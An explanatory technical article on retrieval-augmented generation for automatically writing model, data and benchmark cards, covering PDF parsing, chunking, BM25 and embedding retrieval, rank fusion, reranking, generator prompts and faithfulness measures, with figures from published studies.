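# Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Documentation: Retrievers, Generators, Evaluators and Grounding in Source Papers

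## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what do documentation tasks ask of it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from chosen sources, and a language model uses them to write text. The sources can be an encyclopedia, a company's files, or the scientific paper and code repository behind an AI model. Developers use RAG when the text has to match its sources, as in technical documentation, where a description of a model's training is of little use if the details are wrong.

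A language model on its own is bad at such details. It learns by predicting the next word over a very large body of text, and it keeps only numerical weights, not a copy of the text it could look things up in. When a user asks what data a little-known model was trained on, the language model produces the kind of sentence that usually follows such a question. That sentence tends to be true if the fact appeared often in the training text. If the fact appeared once or never, the sentence is just as fluent and still names a plausible dataset of a plausible size, so the reader can't tell from the wording whether the model recalled the dataset or guessed it. Researchers call a statement that the sources do not support a hallucination. Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, also identify outdated information as a problem, since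 the weights stop changing when training ends.

Retrieval gives the model relevant passages as it writes, so it can paraphrase where it would otherwise guess. Readers can also trace a statement to its source, and developers can update the text by updating the sources, without retraining anything. But the model can still depart from the passages. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) explicitly told their models to keep to the passages, yet they still list hallucination among their system's limitations.

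The name dates from 2020, when Patrick Lewis and colleagues published *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Their search step turned the question and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and ranked the passages by the inner product of each passage's embedding with the question's.

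### From a question to a checked answer

A standard system has a retriever, a generator and an evaluator. CardGen, a system built by Liu and colleagues, writes model cards, which are documents that describe a trained model under set headings. Each heading and its text form a field. For the "training data" field, CardGen's question begins, "Write 1-2 sentences on what the training data of the model is."

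The retriever selects passages for the question. For BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, it selects them from the source paper, which introduced the model, and the README file of the code repository. The system first cuts both into chunks, which it indexes and fetches as units. CardGen then picks twelve chunks for the question, eight from sections that a language model predicts will hold the answer and four from elsewhere in case the prediction is wrong. For BERT, the twelve should include the passage that names English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, a collection of books.

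The generator is the language model that writes the field. It receives the question, the chunks and a role to play, which for this field is a developer, "who writes the code and runs training". It should return a sentence or two naming both collections.

The evaluator scores the passages and the text, and in some systems sends the text back for correction. Liu and colleagues used theirs only to grade finished output. In *Auto-Benchmark Card*, Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) used one during the writing process. Their system splits a draft into atomic statements, each small enough to check alone, and fetches evidence for each. It then gives every statement a score between 0 and 1 for entailment. A passage entails a statement if the passage, when true, makes the statement true. Suppose the generator had added that BERT also learned from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. If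 the evidence neither supports nor contradicts this, the statement scores about 0.5, so whether the system flags it depends on the threshold the designers set. The system sends flagged statements either to a person or to a language model, which rewrites the field using only the relevant evidence.

### Cards for models, datasets and benchmarks

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to report a model's intended use, limitations and measured performance, with results for different demographic groups and conditions. In 2022, Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues proposed data cards, which describe where a dataset came from, how people collected it, whom it represents and what ethical questions it raises. Benchmark cards, which Sokol and colleagues proposed in 2024, describe the tests that researchers run on models, with fields such as purpose, methodology and risks. Hofmann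 and colleagues point out that without a benchmark card, a developer often has to read source code or the original paper to learn what a benchmark measures.

Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, where a card is a text file at the front of a model's page. Developers read cards to choose or adapt a model. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) list other users in *AdaQE-CG*: registries that compare models by capability and licence, auditors who check compliance or fairness, and researchers who track how a model changes between versions.

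It is less clear how much cards influence people's choices. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had almost no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29.0% in one batch of 16 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. In the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, no more than in the comparison group. An American holiday in the weeks after the cards for that batch went up may have hidden an effect, but the samples are too small to tell.

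### What human-written cards contain

Liu and colleagues searched 2,495 human-written model cards for a few keywords. Only 30.54% mentioned weaknesses or limitations, and 15.23% mentioned bias. These figures are a rough measure of disclosure, because a card can use the word "limitation" without disclosing anything useful or describe a flaw without using the word.

In the best-known survey, Liang and colleagues examined Hugging Face in October 2022 and found that 32,111 of its 74,970 models (42.8%) had a model card. These models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Keyword searches for the usual sections found training information in 74.3% of the cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Automated training tools had generated most of the environmental sections. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models included limitations (39.0%) and evaluation (47.0%)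 more often.

By 2025 more models had cards, but many of those cards were short. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million models on the platform and found that 67.04% had a card, with a median card length of 238 words. Cards for models adapted from an existing one are on average about half as long as the parent's card. About 30% of these adapted models have cards containing a phrase like "automatically generated", so some of the rise in coverage is probably boilerplate.

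The newest large count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a tool that extracts documentation into a machine-readable inventory. The tool found dataset information for 39.35% of the models, technical limitations for 16.74% and an assessment of safety risks for 9.76%. These figures are probably too low, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, yet *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes a card for the image generator Stable Diffusion that has a section on intended use. That paper also found material on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Even so, the share with limitations is close to what Liang and colleagues found almost four years earlier by a different method, which makes it hard to see progress.

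Findings about how complete model cards are depend heavily on which cards a study examines. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 cards and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how to explain the model's behaviour. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models of January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Within that group, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers documented governance matters, and who the developer was mattered far more. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, by contrast, found that completeness rises with popularity across 123,013 cards. These findings can both be true if popularity separates maintained models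 from abandoned ones but stops mattering among the most downloaded. The two groups also measured different things, governance keywords in Chae and Kim's study and filled fields in Zhang and Sattari's.

The case for automating documentation is mostly that it saves labour. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, describe writing documentation from scratch as slow, demanding work that developers seldom prioritise. In the test by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee with a research background needed about 40 minutes per card. At that rate, cards for the roughly 613,000 models that had none in the 2025 count would take about 400,000 hours, or some 200 working years. Many of those models are experiments that nobody will reuse, so the real need is smaller, but still well beyond what volunteers do now. Most developers also face little legal pressure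 to do the work. According to Chae and colleagues, the disclosure rules on safety risks in the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 transparency act apply mainly to models above very high thresholds of training computation.

### The task as two maps

Liu and colleagues state the job of writing a card formally. Each test case is a triple (m, p, g) of a human-written card m, the source paper p and the README g. A fixed set Q holds the questions that a full card must answer. The system then consists of two functions:

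f₁: P × G × Q → R

f₂: R × Q → A

The retrieval map f₁ takes a paper, a README and a question, and returns a set of chunks R. The generation map f₂ takes those chunks and the same question, and returns an answer in A. Running both maps for every question and joining the answers in order produces the card. The human-written card m is used only for comparison, not as input to either map.

The generator, f₂, receives a dozen chunks rather than the full paper and README, which average about 6,800 and 2,500 words respectively. If f₁ misses the passage that names the training data, f₂ can leave the field empty or fill it from memory, and retrieval is meant to prevent the latter.

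Q contains 31 questions for a model card, in seven sections: summary, model details, uses, bias and risks, training details, evaluation, and additional information. (A data card has 21 questions.) The questions require very different kinds of work. Finding the licence means looking up one line, while summarising the results means combining figures from several tables. The question on out-of-scope use asks how people might foreseeably misuse the model. A paper may never discuss this, so the generator has to reason beyond its passages or state that it has no answer. The template also includes a question about the carbon emitted in training, a number that Liang and colleagues' count suggests few developers record.

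In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder version of the task, in which a system gets only the paper but its card has to match a reference drawn from the paper, the GitHub repository and the Hugging Face page. They built the reference with a retriever, several generators and an editor, which is another language model that compares the drafts with the sources and merges them. They chose paper-only input because many published models have no repository or Hugging Face page.

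Erfan and colleagues found a link to a paper for only 13.50% of their models. Of those models, 64.93% also had a declared dataset, compared with 35.35% of the models without one. Toma and colleagues varied the inputs to their card generator and found that the paper affected the output more than any other resource. So the models with the worst documentation also tend to have the least material for a retriever to find.

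### Faithfulness, accuracy and completeness

A card can be unfaithful, inaccurate or incomplete, and these problems need different remedies. Faithfulness is the degree to which the sources given to the generator support the card's statements. Accuracy is the degree to which the statements are true, regardless of what the sources contain. Completeness is the share of the required or available information that the card includes.

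A generated card can be faithful to its source paper and still be false. Suppose a paper reports removing every benchmark question from the training data, but the filter missed several hundred. If a card repeats the claim, an evaluator that compares the card with the paper will pass it, because the mistake is in the paper. Liu and colleagues warn of a more ordinary form of this problem: papers and READMEs can overstate what a model does, and a generated card then repeats the overstatement. They suggest filtering or toning down such passages after retrieval. A generator may also add a true fact from memory that none of its retrieved passages contain. That statement is accurate but unfaithful, and a reader cannot check it against the source.

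Hofmann and colleagues illustrate completeness with a benchmark whose documentation lists English and Spanish as the main languages and adds that some questions address Portuguese. A card that lists only "Portuguese" as the language passes the check against the source, since the benchmark does include Portuguese, but it would badly mislead anyone using it to choose a benchmark.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Liu and colleagues asked human raters to judge "accuracy", but defined it as agreement with the model's paper and README, which is faithfulness in the sense above. Hofmann and colleagues also use "factual accuracy" to mean support in the extracted sources. Igbekele and Daramola distinguish between correctness, comprehensiveness and faithfulness.

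Completeness also depends on what the card is compared with. If a paper never mentions a funder, a card with a blank funding field is incomplete against a template but has missed nothing from the paper. *MetaGAI* measures completeness as the share of the reference card's filled fields that the generated card also fills, regardless of whether the text is correct. A generator that invented an answer for every field would therefore get a perfect score. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues score content separately, and they report that the systems they tested tend to trade faithfulness against completeness.

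## How does the retriever find the right passages?

In a single pass, the retriever converts the paper and the repository's files to text, cuts the text into chunks, scores the chunks against a query and gives the few highest-scoring ones to the generator. Any of these steps can lose the passage that contains the answer.

Researchers measure retrievers by checking the top k results against passages that people have marked as relevant:

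precision at k = relevant chunks in the top k ÷ k

recall at k = relevant chunks in the top k ÷ all relevant chunks

In a system like CardGen, which passes twelve chunks to the generator, recall at 12 is the share of the relevant evidence that those chunks contain, and precision at 12 is the share of the chunks that are useful. Recall usually matters more here because the generator can't quote evidence that the retriever missed, whereas it can ignore a useless chunk.

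### From PDF to text

A PDF records where each character sits on the page. It often doesn't record which column comes first or which lines form a table, so a parser has to work this out. Liu and colleagues used SciPDF Parser, which returns a paper as a list of sections. *AdaQE-CG* used Nougat and *MetaGAI* used olmOCR-2, both of which produce Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables.

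Parsers sometimes drop text. For *PeerQA* (2025), a test of question answering over scientific papers, researchers highlighted the passages in their own papers that answer questions from peer reviewers. The parser, GROBID, failed to extract some of the highlighted paragraphs, so no retriever could have found them.

Tables are harder to process than paragraphs. A results table might have a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. When a parser flattens it into a line of text, only word order links each number to its column heading. If a chunk boundary falls halfway down the table, the lower half has no headings. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this structural information loss in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Figures lose even more, since a text-only system keeps at most the caption. Zhang and colleagues list figures and tables as a limitation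 of both their systems. This is a handicap for the evaluation field, where many of the facts are in tables.

*Lit3R* (2026) keeps each type of content as its own type of chunk, using a parser called MinerU that has separate models for page layout, characters, formulas and tables. Across 27,487 machine-learning papers, tables made up 8.3% of the chunks, figures 12.5%, and equations and algorithms 12.8%. So about a third of the chunks came from material that a plain-text pipeline tends to garble or lose.

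### Where to cut

For *MetaGAI*, Zhang and colleagues cut documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 770 English words. Neighbouring chunks share 10% of their text, and the software extends each boundary to the nearest sentence end. A statement near a cut therefore has a good chance of appearing whole in at least one chunk.

In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang and colleagues made each section of the paper a chunk, and the Hugging Face material another. These chunks are probably smaller on average than those in *MetaGAI*. The papers that Liu and colleagues collected have about 6,800 words in 29 sections, or about 235 words per section, which is less than a third of a *MetaGAI* chunk. But section lengths vary far more, and can range from perhaps forty words for acknowledgements to several thousand for experiments.

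Fixed-length chunks make it easy to predict how many will fit in a prompt. Splitting by section keeps together what the writer put together, and the heading often names the topic. Very long chunks work poorly because a single score covers every topic in them. Very short ones lose context. For example, a reader can't tell what "it" means in "We trained on it for 40 epochs" if the name of the dataset is in the previous chunk.

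The two systems' card scores don't show which method is better, because the systems differ in too many other ways. The closest evidence is from *PeerQA*, which compared retrieving paragraphs with retrieving single sentences. SPLADEv3, the retriever with the highest recall, found 66.6% of the relevant paragraphs in its top ten results, but only 37.6% of the relevant sentences. This comparison favors paragraphs, since ten paragraphs hold far more text than ten sentences. The evidence is clearer for a simpler change, putting the paper's title in front of every paragraph. This raised recall at 10 for six of the seven models tested that way, by about one to two and a half percentage points.

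### Matching words and matching meanings

The standard method for matching words is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It scores a chunk c for a query q by adding up a contribution from each query word t:

BM25(q, c) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |c| / L))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the chunk, |c| is the chunk's length and L is the average chunk length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is log(N / n), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain t. A rare word such as "BooksCorpus" therefore counts for much more than "model", which is in nearly every chunk. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before, so the tenth occurrence of "training" adds almost nothing. The constant b, usually 0.75, keeps long chunks from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

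BM25 is good at finding names, version numbers and licence codes, but it misses passages that use different words for the same idea. For example, a search for "training data" doesn't match a sentence that says the model "learned from a corpus of web pages".

Embedding search is meant to close that gap. A neural network makes the embeddings, or vectors, and the retriever compares them by their inner product or their cosine:

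cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so the two give the same ranking when every vector has length 1, as in nearly all leading systems. The retriever computes the chunk vectors once and stores them in an index. A single paper has so few chunks that the retriever can compare the query with all of them. Collections of millions of chunks need an approximate index, which finds most of the nearest vectors without checking them all.

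The network encodes each chunk before it receives the query, so it has to compress several hundred words into one vector without information about what somebody will ask. Details such as a batch size or a licence can easily get lost.

Within a single paper, the neural methods have at most a small advantage over BM25. In *PeerQA*, BM25 had a recall at 10 of 63.9% on plain paragraphs. The single-vector embedding models ranged from 55.7% to 65.6%, and even SPLADEv3, which matches words but first adds related words to the text, was less than three points ahead of BM25. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

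### The limits of a single vector

Some of the weakness of embedding search is mathematical. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents a search can return. Take n documents, and require that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores all of them above the rest by at least 2γ. With vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, this is possible only if

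C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is short. Queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives the limit.

With γ at 0.1, embeddings need at least 3,296 dimensions to be able to return any set of 1,000 documents from a million. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000. A card generator is far from this limit, since the bound for sets of ten from 100 chunks is 13 dimensions.

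But trained models do much worse than the bound. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, in which each document lists what one person likes and each query asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two right answers among 50,000 documents. Leading embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall at 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. In a version with only 46 documents, closer to the number of chunks in a paper, even the best embedding models had a recall at 2 below 60%. Twelve dimensions were enough for this version when the researchers optimised the vectors directly, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the failure.

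LIMIT is an artificial test designed to be hard for embeddings. Replacing the liked items with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and the score of Qwen3's embedding model by 38.9%. Most paragraphs in a paper are also about one thing, unlike a list of somebody's tastes. But a table of training settings is a list of loosely related facts, and so is the end of a README, with its requirements, licence and contact details. Embedding search is probably weakest on passages like these, and much of the information in them is needed for cards.

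### Merging two rankings

Because the two methods fail on different passages, many systems run both. On abstracts about COVID-19, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *SciRet*, found so little overlap between them that the two top-ten lists shared only three or four results on average. The scores themselves don't combine well, since a cosine is at most 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed maximum. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each chunk's position in each list:

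RRF(c) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of c in list i)

As an example, take the query "training data" for BERT, and suppose that the paper and README make 40 chunks of equal length. "Training" occurs in 20 of them and "data" in 10, so their IDF values (with natural logarithms) are 0.69 and 1.39. Three of the chunks are:

- **A**, which names English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus as "the training corpus". It contains "training" once.
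- **B**, which describes adapting BERT to a question-answering task. It contains both words twice.
- **C**, which explains how to format input files. It contains "data" once.

With k₁ at 1.5, a word that occurs twice adds 1.43 times its IDF to the score, so B scores 1.43 × (0.69 + 1.39) = 2.97. The cosines in the table are invented but plausible.

| Chunk | BM25 score (rank) | Cosine (rank) | Fused score | Merged rank |
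|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 (3) | 0.71 (1) | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.03227 | 2 |
| B | 2.97 (1) | 0.66 (2) | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252 | 1 |
| C | 1.39 (2) | 0.38 (3) | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.03200 | 3 |

Only chunk A answers the question, and fusion ranks it second. That raises recall at 2 from 0 to 1 compared with BM25, which ranked it last, but lowers precision at 1 from 1 to 0 compared with embedding search, which ranked it first. The constant 60 makes first place worth less than 2% more than second, so fusion favours chunks that rank fairly well in both lists over a chunk that ranks first in only one.

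The evidence for fusion is weaker than its popularity suggests. Apurba and colleagues report a recall at 10 of 100% for the merged list at two of their three corpus sizes. However, they had no human labels and counted the merged list's own top three results as the relevant ones, which, as they acknowledge, is circular and all but guaranteed a high score. *MuninAI* (2026) reports an independent test on SciFact, where the retriever must find the abstract that bears on a scientific claim. On a measure that gives more credit to relevant results near the top, BM25 scored 0.652, an embedding model 0.479 and the merged list 0.621. The confidence intervals for BM25 and the merged list overlap, so the harm from merging may be small, but there is no sign of a gain. Fusion makes most sense when both rankings are about equally good, which a developer has to measure on the documents in question.

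### Reranking

A reranker processes the query and a chunk together and scores the pair. It can therefore detect that B in the example concerns a different stage of training, which is hard to tell from two vectors computed separately. Reranking requires one run of the model for every pair, so systems rerank only a shortlist.

How much reranking helps depends on the reranker's training data. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), which covers research on the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, compared four rerankers with BM25 query by query. MiniLM-L12 mostly made the results worse, another helped about as often as it hurt, and the other two helped more often than they hurt. Yet a MiniLM-L12 reranker was among the best retrievers in *PeerQA*, which includes many machine learning papers. Apurba and colleagues also report that a reranker trained on web searches lowered precision,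 but this finding has the same flaw as their fusion result, because almost any reordering of the merged list would have counted as a loss.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct test of retrieval inside a single paper. The researchers extracted 500 claims from 100 machine-learning papers, so they knew which section supported each claim and could test whether retrieval found it. Embedding search plus a reranker did best, with a recall at 10 of 0.530, but embedding search alone reached 0.528. The reranker did improve BM25. The researchers also read 150 of the errors that language models made when checking the claims, and traced 36% of them to retrieval misses.

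Those numbers are probably somewhat low. The embedding model and the reranker were both small and old, and papers repeat themselves, so a passage outside the marked section may support the claim just as well. With the best retrieval set-up, one of the models still judged 90.4% of the claims correctly, but every claim was true, so a model that tends to say yes would score well. Even so, it is sobering that a standard pipeline so often missed the marked section when it had only one paper to search.

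### Which field does a passage fill?

Card fields pose a difficulty that ordinary questions don't. Zhang and colleagues tested this while building *MetaGAI*. Two experts judged which chunks were relevant to which fields in ten entries, making 6,116 decisions in all. The researchers kept 276 on which both agreed. Presumably both experts judged these chunks relevant, since they would surely have agreed on far more than 276 irrelevant pairs.

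They then compared two rerankers with three general language models. Each language model received a chunk and a list of fields, and had to name the fields the chunk described and score their relevance from 0 to 4.

| Model | Method | Precision at 1 | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 0.135 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranker | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Classifies chunks | 0.538 | 0.282 |
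| Llama-3.1-8B | Classifies chunks | 0.615 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Classifies chunks | 0.635 | 0.469 |

All five precision scores match fractions of 52, so the test probably had 52 ranked lists. If so, the two rerankers put a relevant chunk first in 7 and 6 lists, while Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 33 and Llama in 32. The gap between the rerankers and the other two models is too large to be noise, but the one-list difference between Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama could be. Model size doesn't explain the larger gap, since Llama and the Qwen reranker both have about 8 billion parameters.

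A more likely explanation is that a field name describes a passage's purpose, which rarely appears in the passage itself. In *MetaGAI*'s template, hardware requirements belong under "Caveats & Recommendations". A sentence such as "inference needs a 24 GB graphics card" fits that field but shares no words with its name and little of its meaning. Matching by similarity also produces false matches. If a paper's related-work section discusses the training data of five earlier models, all five passages will resemble the query "training data" at least as closely as the passage about the new model. A model that classifies the chunk can use the list of subfields to infer where it belongs.

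That list may also have given the language models an advantage, because it told them what each field covers. A reranker might do much better with a full question than with a bare field name. *AdaQE-CG*, from the same group, relies on a reranker and has a language model repeatedly rewrite the queries. CardGen instead handles the mismatch by predicting the relevant sections and searching with an invented answer rather than the question. Classification doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a test limited to cases where the experts agreed, the best model's top five results still missed more than half of the relevant chunks.

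Classifying the chunks takes one language-model call each. The median paper in *MetaGAI* has about 10,000 words, or around 15 chunks, so the model reads about 15,000 tokens plus the instructions. Each call covers all eight fields of a model card, whereas a reranker would need 120 runs to score 15 chunks against every field. Zhang and colleagues' cost index, based on public prices, lists Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.15 for a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. If the unit is US dollars, as it seems to be, classifying a paper's chunks costs well under a cent.

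The method would be a poor choice for searching a large collection. *Lit3R*'s papers make 2.56 million chunks, and each would need a new language model call whenever the list of fields changed, while an embedding index can answer a new query at once. For a single card, the computation is trivial. But classifying every chunk already puts the whole paper through a language model, so the system may not need a retriever.

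### Code, configuration files and prose

Some of the facts on a model card are in the repository's code and settings. A configuration file might give the number of layers as "num_hidden_layers: 12", which looks so unlike a question in English that README paragraphs would tend to push it off the shortlist if all files were ranked together. NVIDIA's model card generator sorts a repository's contents into documentation, configuration files and code, and runs a separate retriever on each before reranking, so it can give more weight to the most reliable type of file. Separate retrievers can also split each type differently. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend indexing code by function or module, together with its comments and dependencies, because splitting it at a fixed length can separate a function's name from what it does.

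NVIDIA doesn't compare this design with a single retriever, but it did test how well the generator works from code and settings alone. It removed every PDF, Markdown and text file from five models' repositories and ran the generator again. The share of fields with meaningful content fell from 91% to 61%, and accuracy fell from 76% to 28%. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because NVIDIA measured the first over completed fields and the second over verifiable ones. The drop is still large enough to suggest that most of the information a card needs is in the prose, and that better code search won't make up for a missing paper or README.

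## How does the generator turn passages into documentation?

For each field, the generator receives an instruction, a description of the field and the retrieved chunks, numbered so that the answer can cite them. The prompt should also specify what to return besides the text, because a reader can't check a bare paragraph without searching the paper again. *MetaGAI* (Zhang et al.) requires four things under each subheading of a field: a short factual answer, a supporting verbatim quotation, the source, and a confidence level from "low" to "certain".

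Here is a shorter prompt in that style for BERT's training data, with chunks that paraphrase the paper and the README:

> Write the "training data" field of a model card for BERT. The field names the training corpora and gives their collection date.
>
> Use only the numbered chunks. Describe only the model the paper introduces, not the models it compares BERT with. For each item, return the text, an exact supporting quotation, the chunk number and your confidence. If the chunks do not contain an item, return "not found".
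>
> Chunk 1 (paper): We pre-train BERT on BooksCorpus (800M words) and English Wikipedia (2,500M words).
>
> Chunk 2 (paper): GPT trains on BooksCorpus (800M words) alone.
>
> Chunk 3 (README): This example fine-tunes BERT on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

A good output would be:

| Item | Text | Quotation | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpora | BERT learned from BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). | "BooksCorpus (800M words) and English Wikipedia (2,500M words)" | Chunk 1, paper | Certain |
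| Date of collection | Not found | | | |

A program can check the quotation by searching for it in the chunk. If the words aren't there, the generator made them up. A genuine quotation may still fail to support the text beside it, and only an evaluator can detect that. The confidence level is the generator's own estimate, so it is mainly useful for deciding which fields a person should read first.

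Quotations would help human writers too. *Unlocking Model Insights* (Singh, Lodwal and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample card for BERT that puts BooksCorpus at 8 billion words, ten times the figure in BERT's paper. A quotation from that paper next to the number would have made the error easy to see.

### What the rules are for

The rule to use only the retrieved chunks is meant to stop the generator from answering from memory, which can be unreliable. Singh and colleagues wrote 20 questions of the kind a model card answers, and annotators extracted the answers for 25 language models from the original papers. The researchers then put the questions to four language models, apparently without supplying the papers, and an expert graded 100 answers from each. ChatGPT-3.5 got 25% completely right, 43% partly right and 32% wrong. The other three, which were much smaller, got none completely right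 and between 83% and 92% wrong.

Many answers were memorised and did not appear in the source papers. ChatGPT often gave three V100 graphics cards as the training hardware, whichever model the question was about. LLaMA 7B credited the translation model mBART with a record on WMT-14, although the mBART paper used later editions of that test. Current generators contain much more knowledge, but their answers about obscure models would still be guesses.

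Other prompts are stricter. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) also requires a citation for every claim. The prompt in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) requires the model to rely on the passages "even if it appears incorrect or implausible", which covers cases where the passages conflict with the model's memory.

Strict wording doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. Aghajani Asl and colleagues examined 200 of their system's errors and found that in 31% the generator had the right evidence and still got the answer wrong. Sometimes it gave a year when the question asked for a decade, and sometimes it picked the wrong entity from several in the passages.

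Papers compare the new model with older ones, so they contain many entities that a generator could wrongly pick. A generator that relied on chunk 2 in the example would report that BERT was trained on BooksCorpus alone. A search for the quoted words wouldn't catch the error, because the quotation is genuine. *MetaGAI* therefore prompts the generator to ignore baselines, pre-training models and comparisons. This rule is too broad for some cards. CardGen's template includes a question about which model a new one was fine-tuned from, and a generator that ignores pre-training models can't answer it. The rule probably has to vary by field.

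Models also tend to fill fields that should stay empty. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, measured this by asking the same question twice, once with a passage that contains the key fact and once with a minimally changed passage that lacks it. They define two error rates:

over-answering = share of questions the model answers when the fact is missing

over-abstention = share of questions it declines when the fact is present

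Most of the 39 models tested erred towards answering. Llama-3.3-70B answered 32.6% of the questions whose passage lacked the necessary fact (over-answering), and declined 7.7% of those whose passage had it. For Gemma-4-31B, the rates were 23.0% and 7.5%. Letting models reason first did not affect them all the same way. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's over-answering rate from 27.9% to 56.6%, but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 32.1% to 17.3%.

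Some of the unsupported answers were correct, so the models had recalled them. On a card, such an answer would be accurate but unfaithful. All 39 models have open weights and at most about 70 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

"Not found" can mean that the paper never gives the fact or that the retriever missed it, and the generator can't distinguish the two cases. How often fields are marked as missing also depends on the model. When two models edited *MetaGAI*'s drafts into reference cards, one marked about 8% of fields as not provided, while the other marked 17% on model cards and 20% on data cards.

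### How much depends on the generator

Two tests of CardGen from 2024 separate the generator's contribution from the retriever's. In one, Liu and colleagues skipped the generator and used the retrieved chunks as the field's text. On answer relevance, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a text addresses the question, the raw chunks scored about 81 and the generated answers about 91. The gap was similar for all four language models. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, also rated the generated answers easier to understand in at least 94% of comparisons.

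Neither measure assesses faithfulness to the source. No generated text could be more faithful than the raw chunks, since they are the source. Writing makes the field readable, but it is also the step where unsupported statements enter.

In the other test, Liu and colleagues kept the chunks that the GPT-3.5 pipeline had retrieved and changed only the model that wrote the answers. The scores show how far the chunks supported the text:

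| Field | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 81.93 | 73.84 |
| Description | 79.30 | 63.99 |
| Results summary | 72.66 | 47.50 |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 46.42 | 24.28 |
| Direct use | 41.23 | 14.61 |

Both models received the same chunks, so better retrieval can't explain the gaps of 8 to 27 points. GPT-3.5 was also the judge and may have scored its own text too highly. But Liu and colleagues found that its scores mostly agreed with GPT-4's, and the bias would have to be very large to explain the bottom rows.

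The differences between fields are even larger than those between models, and I suspect the questions are part of the reason. The direct-use question is about how to use the model without further training, and it calls for a code snippet "if necessary". Few papers contain one, so a generator that supplies one anyway writes it from memory. Asking for "foreseeable" harms has much the same effect.

Length may matter too, because each extra sentence could depart from the source. When each model ran the whole pipeline, Llama 2 70B's cards averaged 6,210 words and GPT-3.5's averaged 4,024. These models are now old. In the same paper, the newer Claude 3 Opus scored 78.23 on direct use, though it did its own retrieval and GPT-4 was the judge.

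### Several drafts of one field

*MetaGAI* used three small models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) to draft its reference cards instead of relying on one, because Zhang and colleagues reasoned that models with different designs would pick up different details. Each model drafted every field without seeing the others' work.

Agreement among the drafts does not necessarily mean that they are right. Zhang and colleagues compared the drafts using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are from their embeddings. Ethical considerations were among the fields with the most agreement, with an average similarity of 0.848. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing evidence, because all three models wrote much the same placeholder when the sources had nothing on ethics.

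Voting among models works for arithmetic because there are many wrong answers and only one right one. But drafts can agree that a paper doesn't discuss ethics simply because there is more or less only one way to write that. A system that treated agreement as confidence would therefore give some of its highest ratings to fields with almost no information. Zhang and colleagues don't count these placeholders, so it's unclear how common the problem is. A simple remedy is to compare the quotations too, since three drafts that agree and quote the same passage are much better evidence than three that agree and quote nothing.

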